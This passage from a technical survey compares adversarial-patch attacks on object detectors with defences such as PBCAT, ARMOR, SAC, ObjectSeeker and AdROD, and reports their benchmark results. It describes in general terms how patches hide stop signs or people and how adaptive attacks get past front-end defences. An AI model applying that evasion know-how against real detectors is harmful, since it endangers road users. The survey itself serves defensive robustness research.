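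A printed patch works only at some distances. *AdROD* tested one on a stop sign by driving a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector until the camera was within 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and 46% of frames closer than that. The camera couldn't resolve the pattern from far away, and the patch was less effective at close range because its optimisation had included few close-ups.

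### Hiding objects, inventing them and acting from elsewhere

Most patch attacks are meant to hide the object that carries the patch. Others make the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a road sign. *AdROD* does not cover attacks that invent objects, and the training methods below were tested almost entirely on attacks that hide them.

A patch can also work from elsewhere in the image, but it must be much larger. Zhu and colleagues enlarged patches until the attack succeeded. To hide a person from Faster R-CNN, a patch in the middle of the body needed an area equal to 19% of the person's on average, while one that started in the corner of the image needed 97%. On SSD the figures were 7% and 39%. They explain that a patch has no effect until it reaches the region of the image that the detector uses to predict the person.

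Displacing a box also takes more area than hiding the object. For the patch in the middle of the body, the area needed on Faster R-CNN rose from 19% to 26%.

### Patch content and position as inner variables

With patches, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P,\,u}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\, L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta((1-M_u)\odot x + M_u\odot T(P)),\,\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\Big].$$

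This version gives the attacker a new patch for every image. An attacker who prints only one patch has a harder task, because the same $P$ must work on all the images.

Optimising the pattern alone takes many steps. With a step size of 2, changing a pixel value by the limit of ε = 8 takes four steps, while crossing the full range from 0 to 255 takes 128 steps. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, optimising one reusable patch took about 3.5 hours on a fast graphics card.

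Position is even harder to optimize because the mask jumps from 0 to 1 at the patch's edge, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to $u$. Zhu and colleagues replaced the sharp edge with a gradual one. The best pattern and the best position depend on each other, and updating both at once was unstable, so they alternated between them. Their attack took about 370 seconds per image. At that speed, one pass through COCO's 118,000 training images would take about 500 days on one GPU.

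Detection images also contain several objects, each of which may carry a patch. *PBCAT* estimates how much computation earlier methods for classifiers would need in a detector. One of them, AT-LO, compares $t$ candidate positions at each of $k$ steps, so with $n$ objects it needs $nk(1+t)$ passes through the network for each weight update. With seven objects, ten steps and four candidates, it needs 350 passes.

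The trainer also has to avoid teaching the detector to use the patches as clues. If patches always appear at the same place within a box, the detector can infer the box from the patch. If too many people in the training images carry one, the detector may treat the patch as part of a person and report people wherever a patch appears. *PBCAT* therefore puts patches in only about half of the boxes, at random positions. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* puts them on only a quarter of the people.

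### Whether training on small perturbations helps

Adversarial training on small changes to the whole image does not require searching for patches. It may not protect against them, though, because training at ε = 4 includes no large changes concentrated in one place.

*PBCAT* tested this with Li and colleagues' recipe on three detectors. The first attack in the table puts a small square patch, computed with 200 PGD steps, on every object in the COCO images. The other three are designed to hide people from the detector. AdvPatch is a square held in front of the body, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for clothes, and AdvCaT is a pattern that resembles camouflage. *PBCAT* applied all four attacks digitally, with full access to the detector. The scores are AP50.

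| Detector | Training | COCO patches | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | Small perturbations | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Small perturbations | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
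| | Small perturbations | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on small perturbations raised nine of the twelve scores, often by a lot. It helped Faster R-CNN against every attack, but it gave DN-DETR no protection against adversarial clothing and lowered FCOS's score under AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9%.

The FCOS result may reflect the attack more than the training. The ordinary FCOS keeps 53.9% under a direct attack, which is suspiciously high when DN-DETR keeps 2.4%, so AdvPatch may have optimised poorly against the ordinary FCOS. Testing that detector on the patches made for the adversarially trained FCOS would help to settle this.

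The protection also varies with the training method. A Faster R-CNN trained with MTD, without a robust backbone, scored 54.6% under AdvPatch and 34.5% under AdvCaT, close to the recipe's results, but only 1.4% under AdvTexture.

### How PBCAT combines patches and noise

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) adds patches to the small perturbations. For each training image, it does the following:

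1. It picks a random position in about half of the labelled boxes and marks out a square there, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. In a square box, this covers 16% of the area.
2. It divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where the loss gradient is largest on average.
3. It changes the pixels in those parts by up to 64 on the scale from 0 to 255, and adds noise of up to 4 to the whole image.
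4. It uses one backward pass to update the weights, the patches and the noise together, as in free adversarial training, with eight updates per batch.

PBCAT takes a random square and uses the gradient to find and attack the parts of it that matter most, rather than searching for the best place for a patch. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for Li and colleagues' recipe, whose robust backbone it also uses.

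The training patches are therefore weaker than real ones, which can change a pixel by any amount. For FCOS and DN-DETR, the training patches could change a pixel by at most 32. PBCAT still scores best in every column for all three detectors, although on the COCO patches it beats the recipe by only about a point on FCOS and DN-DETR.

Removing parts of the method from Faster R-CNN gives a less obvious result.

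| Training images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

(The paper gives 60.2% for AdvTexture in its main comparison and 63.3% here.)

Training on patches alone did not help, even against AdvPatch, where the ordinary detector scores 37.3%. Training on small perturbations alone worked far better. Adding whole patches to the perturbations helped against AdvPatch but seems to have hurt against clothing, since training without patches scores 30.5% and 39.6% there. The gain against clothing comes from selecting parts of the patch by gradient. Choosing half of the parts at random instead gave scores of 59.0%, 14.2% and 47.0%.

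Larger training patches didn't solve the problem of adversarial clothing either. With each square patch divided into 16 parts, doubling the patch's side length lowered the score under AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. *PBCAT* suggests that large unrestricted patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from, or exceed the model's capacity.

These results are sensitive to the settings. Under AdvTexture, the score was 60.2% when half of the parts were kept, but fell to 43.7% when 30% were kept and 19.0% when 70% were kept. These trials used the same three attacks as the paper's main results, so the chosen settings may work better against those attacks than against new attacks.

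Some evidence suggests that hidden gradients don't explain the apparent robustness. Patches made on one PBCAT detector did less damage to the other two than patches made directly against those two. Two further patch attacks, computed on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, left the PBCAT version with 90.9% and 86.3%.

*PBCAT* provides little evidence from the physical world. It reports that the detector found people in adversarial clothing in most frames of four videos, but gives no figures. It argues that digital tests are enough because printing usually weakens an attack. That is reasonable for a fixed pattern, but digital tests don't replace measuring how often the detector fails on real footage.

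### Retraining against each new patch

A detector trained on one set of patches may still fail against new patches optimised against it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* studied this problem with YOLOv10 over several rounds. In each round, the researchers optimised new patches against the latest detector, then trained a detector on images of people carrying them. They tested every detector on patches from every round, using patches that had not appeared in training.

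Comparing the results with those for plain grey squares separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a person. On unaltered images, the detectors had a COCO AP for people of 0.58 or 0.59, so retraining barely reduced accuracy. Grey squares lowered the ordinary detector's score to 0.52.

When each detector trained only on the newest patch, adversarial patches still lowered the score by another 0.10 on average. With three new patches per round, each detector did better against the patches it had trained on, but the next detector did worse against them. Keeping the patches from all earlier rounds in the training set removed this forgetting. Later detectors were then more robust on average, but none fully recovered the score for grey squares. The paper concludes that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

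The contest probably understates what adversarial training can do, because each detector was trained on only a handful of fixed patches, whereas PBCAT updates its patches with every batch. But slow patch optimisation limited the number of rounds, so it is unknown whether the defender would eventually win.

### When the test patch differs from the training patch

A defender also can't know which object an attacker will target. *AdROD* compares its own defence with adversarially trained detectors, including one trained on patches on stop signs. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against that detector, averaged over the attacks on each target. An attack succeeds in a frame if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

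| Target | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 66% | 16% |
| Traffic lights | 59% | 36% |
| Cars | 89% | 56% |
| People | 64% | 66% |

The training cut successful attacks on stop signs by three quarters and those on traffic lights and cars by more than a third, but it did not reduce successful attacks on people. So robustness to patches can carry over to other classes, but not reliably. The patches and photographs also differed between targets, so class may not be the only reason the results varied.

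*AdROD*'s other baseline was trained with patches on people, and its robustness also carried over poorly to stop signs. Both baselines lost accuracy on clean images across all of COCO, with AP falling from 37.1 to 34.6 for one and 34.4 for the other.

Adversarial training on the attacked class isn't enough if the type of patch changes. *AdROD* tested stop signs covered with semi-transparent overlays instead of solid patches. The detector adversarially trained on stop signs had been slightly more robust to solid patches than *AdROD*'s own defence, a changing set of detectors that isn't trained on attacks. But it was less robust than that defence to overlays with an opacity of up to 0.3. More opaque overlays distorted the sign so much that every detector performed worse.

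### ARMOR: random patches and masked backgrounds

Training on particular optimised patches may tie a detector to those patches. One option is to fill the training patches with random pixels instead, as *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) does. Strictly speaking, this isn't adversarial training, because nothing maximises the loss.

Wang and colleagues' detector finds cars in images taken from above, and the attacker puts a printed patch on the car's roof. A new camera location may have only a few hundred labelled images. The researchers write that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable on so little data and gave bad results, but they don't report the scores.

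ARMOR starts from a YOLOv3 already trained on aerial images of cars and fine-tunes it in three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the new site.
2. Fine-tuning on images where everything outside the labelled boxes is black and every car has a random patch at its centre.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of these images and the originals with their backgrounds.

Blacking out the background is meant to make the detector rely only on the car. But a detector trained only on black backgrounds can learn to report a car wherever the image isn't black, which the last phase corrects.

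The main test used 843 frames from a camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The table shows what each step adds. Confidence is the detector's average score for the real cars, and a typical threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The transferred patch was made for the detector before fine-tuning, and the defence-aware patch was made for the finished detector.

| Fine-tuning | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transferred patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
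|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With masked backgrounds as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

ARMOR raises confidence substantially, mostly because of the masked backgrounds. Its advantage in AP is smaller, at 0.97 against 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning under the defence-aware patch. The ordinarily fine-tuned detector must therefore still have ranked the attacked cars above almost everything else in the images, despite its low confidence in them. Lowering the reporting threshold might have recovered many of these cars on this street without new training, but it would be riskier in a busier scene, where more false detections could have similar scores.

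Wang and colleagues also varied the defence-aware attack. Averaging over all detections instead of attacking the most confident one lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.52, and starting from a random pattern lowered it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. They changed only one setting at a time, and combining changes might lower the confidence further.

The proposed explanation for ARMOR's robustness is that the detector has learned a more compact representation of cars, but the measurements support this only weakly. The estimated number of dimensions fell from 1.74 to 1.64, with a spread of more than 0.5 in both cases, and the comparison was with the detector before any fine-tuning at the site.

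ARMOR also helped on 541 drone images of a car park. Against a patch made with knowledge of the defence, confidence was 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 with ordinary fine-tuning. With ARMOR, confidence was 0.78 when patches were laid around a parked car instead of on it, but these were existing patches made without knowledge of the defence. Optimising new ones would have taken over 600 times as much computation as optimising a roof patch.

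The team stuck a printed patch on the roof of a real car in the side street. Average confidence was 0.01 before fine-tuning, 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR. They also imitated fast traffic with three palm-sized toy cars, whose motion blurred the image. With the patch on the toy cars, confidence was 0.59 with ARMOR and 0.23 with ordinary fine-tuning. ARMOR was less confident than ordinary fine-tuning when there was no patch, at 0.65 against 0.95. All the printed patches were transferred ones, so ARMOR has not yet been tested against a printed patch designed to defeat it.

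## Finding and removing patches before detection

A detector trained against patches has to recognise an object while the patch is still in view. A front-end defence removes the patch first. It estimates which pixels belong to a patch, blacks them out or repaints them, and passes the result to an otherwise unchanged detector. If $\hat M$ is the estimated mask, with 1 for every pixel it assigns to a patch, a front end that blacks out pixels gives the detector

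$$\hat x = x\odot(1-\hat M).$$

One front end can protect many detectors because they need no retraining. Removing a patch can also help a detector find objects some distance from the patch. But the defence doesn't work if it misses the patch, and it harms detection if it covers a real object.

### Training a network to find patches

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a small segmentation network to mark patches pixel by pixel. They built their defence, SAC, in three steps:

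1. They attacked an ordinary Faster R-CNN to make 55,000 images with patches, and trained the segmenter to output the mask of each patch.
2. They attacked the segmenter itself, searching for patches it would fail to mark, and trained it on those patches and on clean images.
3. They added a shape-completion rule that fills gaps in the segmenter's output.

The second step is adversarial training of the segmenter instead of the detector. It needs no object labels, because the trainer knows where each patch is. The two training steps took about 83 GPU-hours on COCO, not counting the time to make the 55,000 images. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran ten epochs of adversarial training on a Faster R-CNN, which took about 3,200 GPU-hours.

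Shape completion assumes that the patch is a square with one of a few possible side lengths $s$. It covers every $s\times s$ square whose mask $M_s$ is close enough to the segmenter's mask $\hat M_0$:

$$\frac{d(\hat M_0, M_s)}{s^2}\le\gamma,$$

where $d$ counts the pixels on which the two masks differ. Suppose the patch is 10 × 10 pixels and $\gamma$ is 0.2. If the segmenter finds 85 of the 100 patch pixels and wrongly marks 3 others, the masks differ on 18 pixels, so the rule covers the whole patch. It may also cover some of the surroundings. Even if the segmenter's output is perfect, a square shifted sideways by one pixel differs on only 20 pixels, so the final mask extends one pixel beyond the patch on each side.

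The rule is certain to cover the patch only if the segmenter's error stays below the limit, which is not guaranteed under attack. Liu and colleagues therefore tested SAC with an adaptive attack, which computes its gradient through both the front end and the detector. They placed one 100 × 100 patch at a random position in each of 1,000 COCO images. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Defence | Clean | Attack on the detector alone | Adaptive attack |
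|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression and Local Gradients Smoothing seem to work until the attacker takes them into account. SAC loses only a point, mainly because of the adversarial training. Under the adaptive attack, the segmenter scored 18.7% after the first step, 40.5% after the second and 44.0% with shape completion. The adversarially trained detector is probably a weak baseline, because it was trained for only ten epochs without a robust backbone.

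SAC also reduced the success rate of printed patches meant to make a detector report a chosen object, from 7.97% to 2.17% (from 11 to 3 of 138 test photographs). The patches had been made for other detectors, which explains why so few worked even without a defence.

### Gradients, entropy and unusual content

Other front ends look for a property that patches are supposed to share. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for large local gradients, meaning sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and smooths the regions that contain them. (These are not the gradients of the loss that an attacker follows.) Jedi looks for high local entropy. In its simplest form, the entropy of a small window is

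$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels in the window with value $v$.

The two cues can give opposite results. A fine black-and-white checkerboard has the largest possible gradients but an entropy of only 1 bit. A smooth ramp through all 256 shades of grey has an entropy of 8 bits, although neighbouring pixels differ by at most one shade. Both cues can also give false positives on leaves, gravel and printed text, which have strong local variation.

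PAD and NutNet rely less on a fixed pixel statistic. PAD divides the image with Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and looks for regions whose content differs in meaning from the rest of the image. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images.

### Nine front ends on the same patches

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using patches designed to hide people. They optimised the patches against the undefended detectors. The table gives the average AP50 for people across all detectors and attacks, and the lowest AP50 for any one combination of detector and attack.

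| Defence | How it finds patches | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | differences in content | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | local gradients | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | "patch" as an extra class in the detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | trained segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | local entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
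| Zmask | unusually strong activations in the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| None | – | 30.7 | – |

The top three methods' averages are within a point of each other, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and takes 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD takes about 30 seconds. LGS ranks above SAC, the reverse of their order in Liu and colleagues' tests. SAC's segmenter was trained on one kind of square patch, whereas this comparison included 13 attacks with patches of many shapes and styles.

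NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Covering part of a patch may be enough to break its pattern, and a mask that covers the whole patch can still hurt detection if it also covers part of the person.

Masking the wrong regions can weaken a defence, as tests of PAD show. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. On the resulting 540 frames, PAD performed worse than many of the defences it had beaten on digital images. It still found the patches, but it often misidentified people as patches and masked them too.

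Front ends can also reduce detection accuracy on images that contain no patch. *AdROD* measured this on clean COCO images with a small YOLO detector. SAC lowered AP only from 37.1 to 36.9, but LGS lowered it to 30.1, a larger drop than for either of the paper's two adversarially trained detectors.

### Whether a patch has to look unnatural

All these methods assume that a patch looks unlike ordinary image content, so an attacker might try to make one that doesn't. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of naturalistic patch, GNAP and DM-NAP, which come from image generators and can look like a dog or a cartoon. SAC changed the detectors' scores by less than 0.2 points under either patch. PAD and NutNet raised the scores by 7 to 13 points, compared with 31 to 38 points against two of the noisier patches, T-SEA and AdvPatch.

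Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between naturalistic and noisier patches, contrary to the usual explanation that naturalistic patches contain less fine, high-frequency detail. However, the noisier patches had statistics similar to one another, while those of the naturalistic patches were further from that group, so a defence that has learned one group may not recognise the other. When they retrained SAC on a much wider range of patches, its score rose from 70.0% to 76.9% under GNAP. Under AdvCloak, an attack left out of the new training set, it rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Ad-YOLO improved by only 4 points under AdvCloak, so variety in the training patches doesn't help every defence equally.

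But naturalistic patches also did much less damage to undefended detectors, so a defence had less to recover. The detectors scored 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, compared with 33.9% under AdvPatch. Against each of the six defences, one of the three noisier patches produced the lowest score, so an attacker limited to these five ready-made patches would still have chosen a noisy one.

*AdROD*'s results for smooth patches follow the same pattern. The researchers put either an ordinary adversarial patch or a smooth-textured version of it on stop signs and measured how often each attack succeeded.

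| Defence | Ordinary patch | Smooth patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% |
| LGS | 52.1% | 41.4% |
| Jedi | 65.5% | 48.3% |
| SAC | 72.8% | 37.5% |

With the smooth patch, LGS and Jedi are worse than no defence, probably because they alter other parts of the image while leaving the patch in place. The paper concludes that smooth textures evade both methods. However, smoothing the patch also halved its success against the undefended detector, and the ordinary patch is still more effective against every defence in the table. LGS and Jedi do little against the ordinary patch, which is a more serious problem. SAC doesn't change either result, so its segmenter apparently failed to find these patches, which are neither square nor made of the noise it was trained on.

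### Attacks designed around a front end

These patches were designed without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker can look for a pattern that is hard for the front end to find but still effective against the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that front ends differ widely in how well they withstand such attacks.

LGS was among the easier defenses to bypass, because the attacker can add a penalty for rough textures to the patch's loss. Jedi and Zmask were harder to bypass. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs high entropy and strong activations to work, so an attacker who suppresses them weakens the attack. The smooth patch on the stop sign is consistent with this, since it got past Jedi but lost much of its strength.

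PAD was hardly affected, and DIFFender was harder to attack than NutNet. The proposed reasons are that PAD includes a large model through which it is difficult to optimise a patch, and that DIFFender's output is partly random, which makes the attacker's gradients noisy. Neither reason rules out an effective patch. RobustDet also looked safe until someone changed the attack's step size, so the results for PAD and DIFFender may reflect the limits of the attack.

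SAC lost one point under Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack, but Zheng and colleagues later found it easy to bypass. Liu and colleagues used the strongest adaptive attack they had found, with a new patch for every image. Zheng and colleagues had a harder task, because each of their patches had to work on many images. Their success is therefore strong evidence that SAC's original score was too high.

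### ObjectSeeker and certified recall

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image, with masks placed so that some are certain to cover the whole patch. The method therefore doesn't need to recognise the patch. For some objects, this makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size could hide them from the detector.

The method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image in two, and ObjectSeeker blacks out first one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked copies. It then does the following:

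1. It runs the detector on the original image and on every masked copy.
2. It drops a box found on a masked copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class found on the original image.
3. It groups the remaining boxes that overlap, replaces each group with one box that covers them all, and adds these to the boxes from the original image.

Suppose a 300 × 300 pixel image shows a dog that fills the square from 100 to 200 in both directions. The lines are 10 pixels apart. An attacker may place one 30 × 30 pixel patch (1% of the image) and fill it with anything.

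If the patch is to the right of the dog, say from 240 to 270, a vertical line at 220 separates the two. The copy with everything to the right of that line blacked out contains the whole dog and none of the patch, so the attacker can't influence the detector's output on it.

If the patch is in the middle of the dog, from 135 to 165 in both directions, the copies that hide it show at most a strip 30 pixels wide along one edge of the dog. Suppose the detector still recognises a dog in the left strip and draws a 30 × 100 pixel box around it. The attacker could try to remove this box by making the detector report a false dog on the original image, but ObjectSeeker drops the strip's box only if the false box covers more than 60% of it, or 1,800 of its 3,000 pixels. The false box then covers more than 18% of the real dog and has the correct label, so ObjectSeeker still reports a dog there.

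In general, let $b$ be the object's true box, $b_m$ a box found on a copy that hides the patch, and $|\cdot|$ the area. The final output is certain to include a box of the right class that covers more than a share $T$ of the object if

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m\setminus b|}{|b|} > T.$$

The second term subtracts the part of $b_m$ that lies outside the object. Xiang and colleagues certify an object only if they find at least one such box for every position the patch could take. If the detector can't recognise the dog from any of the four strips around a central patch, the dog is not certified, even if every other position passes.

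Certified recall is the share of labelled objects that pass this test. It depends on the share of objects the detector finds on clean images, so Xiang and colleagues fix this clean recall at 80% for VOC and 60% for COCO. The table gives certified recall for YOLOR, a one-stage detector, against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with $T=0$. A "far" patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's width and height.

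| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Overlapping the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Clean AP50 fell by only 1.4 points on VOC and 1.0 on COCO. Certified recall for patches that don't overlap the object barely changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. An overlapping patch is much harder to handle, because it can cover most of a small object and leave too little to recognise.

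Median smoothing could certify only tiny changes to the whole image, whereas this certificate allows any change inside the patch but guarantees less about the detection. With $T=0$, a box counts even if it overlaps the dog by only a few pixels or covers the whole image. The certificate also doesn't cover invented objects, and the proof for one patch doesn't extend to two. Handling two patches requires combining masks in pairs, which with 30 lines in each direction would take about 7,000 copies instead of 120. In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches of half the size, certified recall for overlapping patches was 5.1%.

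ObjectSeeker offers a guarantee for some objects, but it isn't the strongest defence in practice. Under the T-SEA attack with one patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP50 for people of 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. In *AdROD*'s tests, ObjectSeeker lowered the success rate of the ordinary stop-sign patch only from 72.8% to 65.1%. Those patches overlap the sign, and ObjectSeeker's certified recall is lowest when a patch overlaps the object. *AdROD* also counts a badly placed box as a successful attack, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows badly placed boxes.

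Running time is another obstacle. *AdROD* found that ObjectSeeker took almost 97 times as long as the detector alone. The detector can process the masked copies in parallel. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second on VOC this way, with eight GPUs and further optimisation.

### AdROD: a new set of detectors for every frame

AdROD uses new detectors for every video frame instead of locating or masking patches, because a patch works best on the detector it was made for. A hypernetwork turns random noise into ten variations of a detector for each frame, so even an attacker who knows the whole system doesn't know which detectors will process the next frame.

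Generating all the weights of a modern detector would take an enormous hypernetwork, so AdROD generates only a small correction to each layer. If the layer's weights form a matrix $\Theta$ of size $b\times a$, the new weights are

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA,$$

where $B$ is $b\times 4$ and $A$ is $4\times a$. For a 256 × 256 layer, the hypernetwork has to output 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduced its own size from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

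Each variation also receives its own scrambled version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within every 4 × 4 block. The hypernetwork trains only on clean images, with a penalty if the variations' weights are too similar. Different weights alone lowered the success rate of the stop-sign patch from 70.5% to 61.3%, and scrambling alone lowered it to 49.8%, but together they lowered it to 19.5%.

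To limit false detections from the ten detectors, the first version, AdROD-I, keeps only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the ten less confident ones on which the detectors disagree most. A patch seldom hides an object from all ten detectors, so they tend to disagree about an attacked object, while they often agree on an ordinary false detection. AdROD-I then merges these detections with the original detector's output. On clean COCO images, its AP is 35.8, compared with 37.1 for the original detector.

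The table shows how often patches on other kinds of object succeeded. *AdROD*'s researchers made all of them for the undefended detector.

| Target and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 58.7% | 52.4% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 54.7% | 51.2% | 20.2% |
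| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 24.7% |

SAC does well against two of the patches and badly against the other two. AdROD-I is much more consistent, although SAC beats it on the traffic light. This comparison omits NutNet and PAD, which Zheng and colleagues ranked highest.

When the attacker knew AdROD's design and optimised the stop-sign patch against detectors from the same hypernetwork, the success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. An attack that also optimised for agreement between the detectors was less successful. But patches optimised against ten generated detectors at once fooled even the ordinary detector in only 22% to 33% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the original patch. This suggests that the optimisation worked poorly, so a better optimiser could raise the success rate against AdROD too.

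AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as a single detector, and ran at 5.4 frames per second on a small computer made for vehicles. AdROD-II is faster because it normally runs only the ordinary detector and tracks its detections over time. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system switches on the other detectors. It ran at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and 13.9 under attack. On the drive towards a stop sign with a printed patch, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

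AdROD-II has to detect an object once before it can detect its disappearance, so a patch that hides the object from the first frame would never trigger it. In a driving simulator, neither version missed an attacked stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one at 40 km/h because it had too few frames to start tracking the sign.

### Front ends and adversarial training together

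SAC's segmenter, like a detector trained against patches, works best on patches similar to those it was trained on. LGS and Jedi need no example patches, but they depend on the attacker keeping the texture rough or unpredictable. ObjectSeeker makes no assumption about a patch's appearance, only about the number of patches and how much of the object they leave visible.

Front ends also work only against attacks that can be cut out of the image. *PBCAT* points out that most defences against physical attacks deal only with patches, the simplest kind. A perfect mask for adversarial clothing would remove most of the person along with the pattern, and small changes spread over the whole image leave no region to mask. Adversarial training can address both kinds of attack.

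A developer can put a front end before an adversarially trained detector. Even a perfect mask leaves a black area where the patch was, and an ordinary detector may have trouble with a partly missing object. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks. Training on real patches as well would give the detector some protection when the front end misses one.

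An attacker would then need a patch that both gets past the front end and fools a robust detector. Making patches smooth or natural weakened them considerably even against ordinary detectors, so the combination could be more robust than either defence alone. Zheng and colleagues and *AdROD* tested each defence separately, so the gain has not yet been measured. Measuring it would require an adaptive attack on both stages at once, because a patch that fails against each defence alone might still succeed by making the front end mask the object itself.
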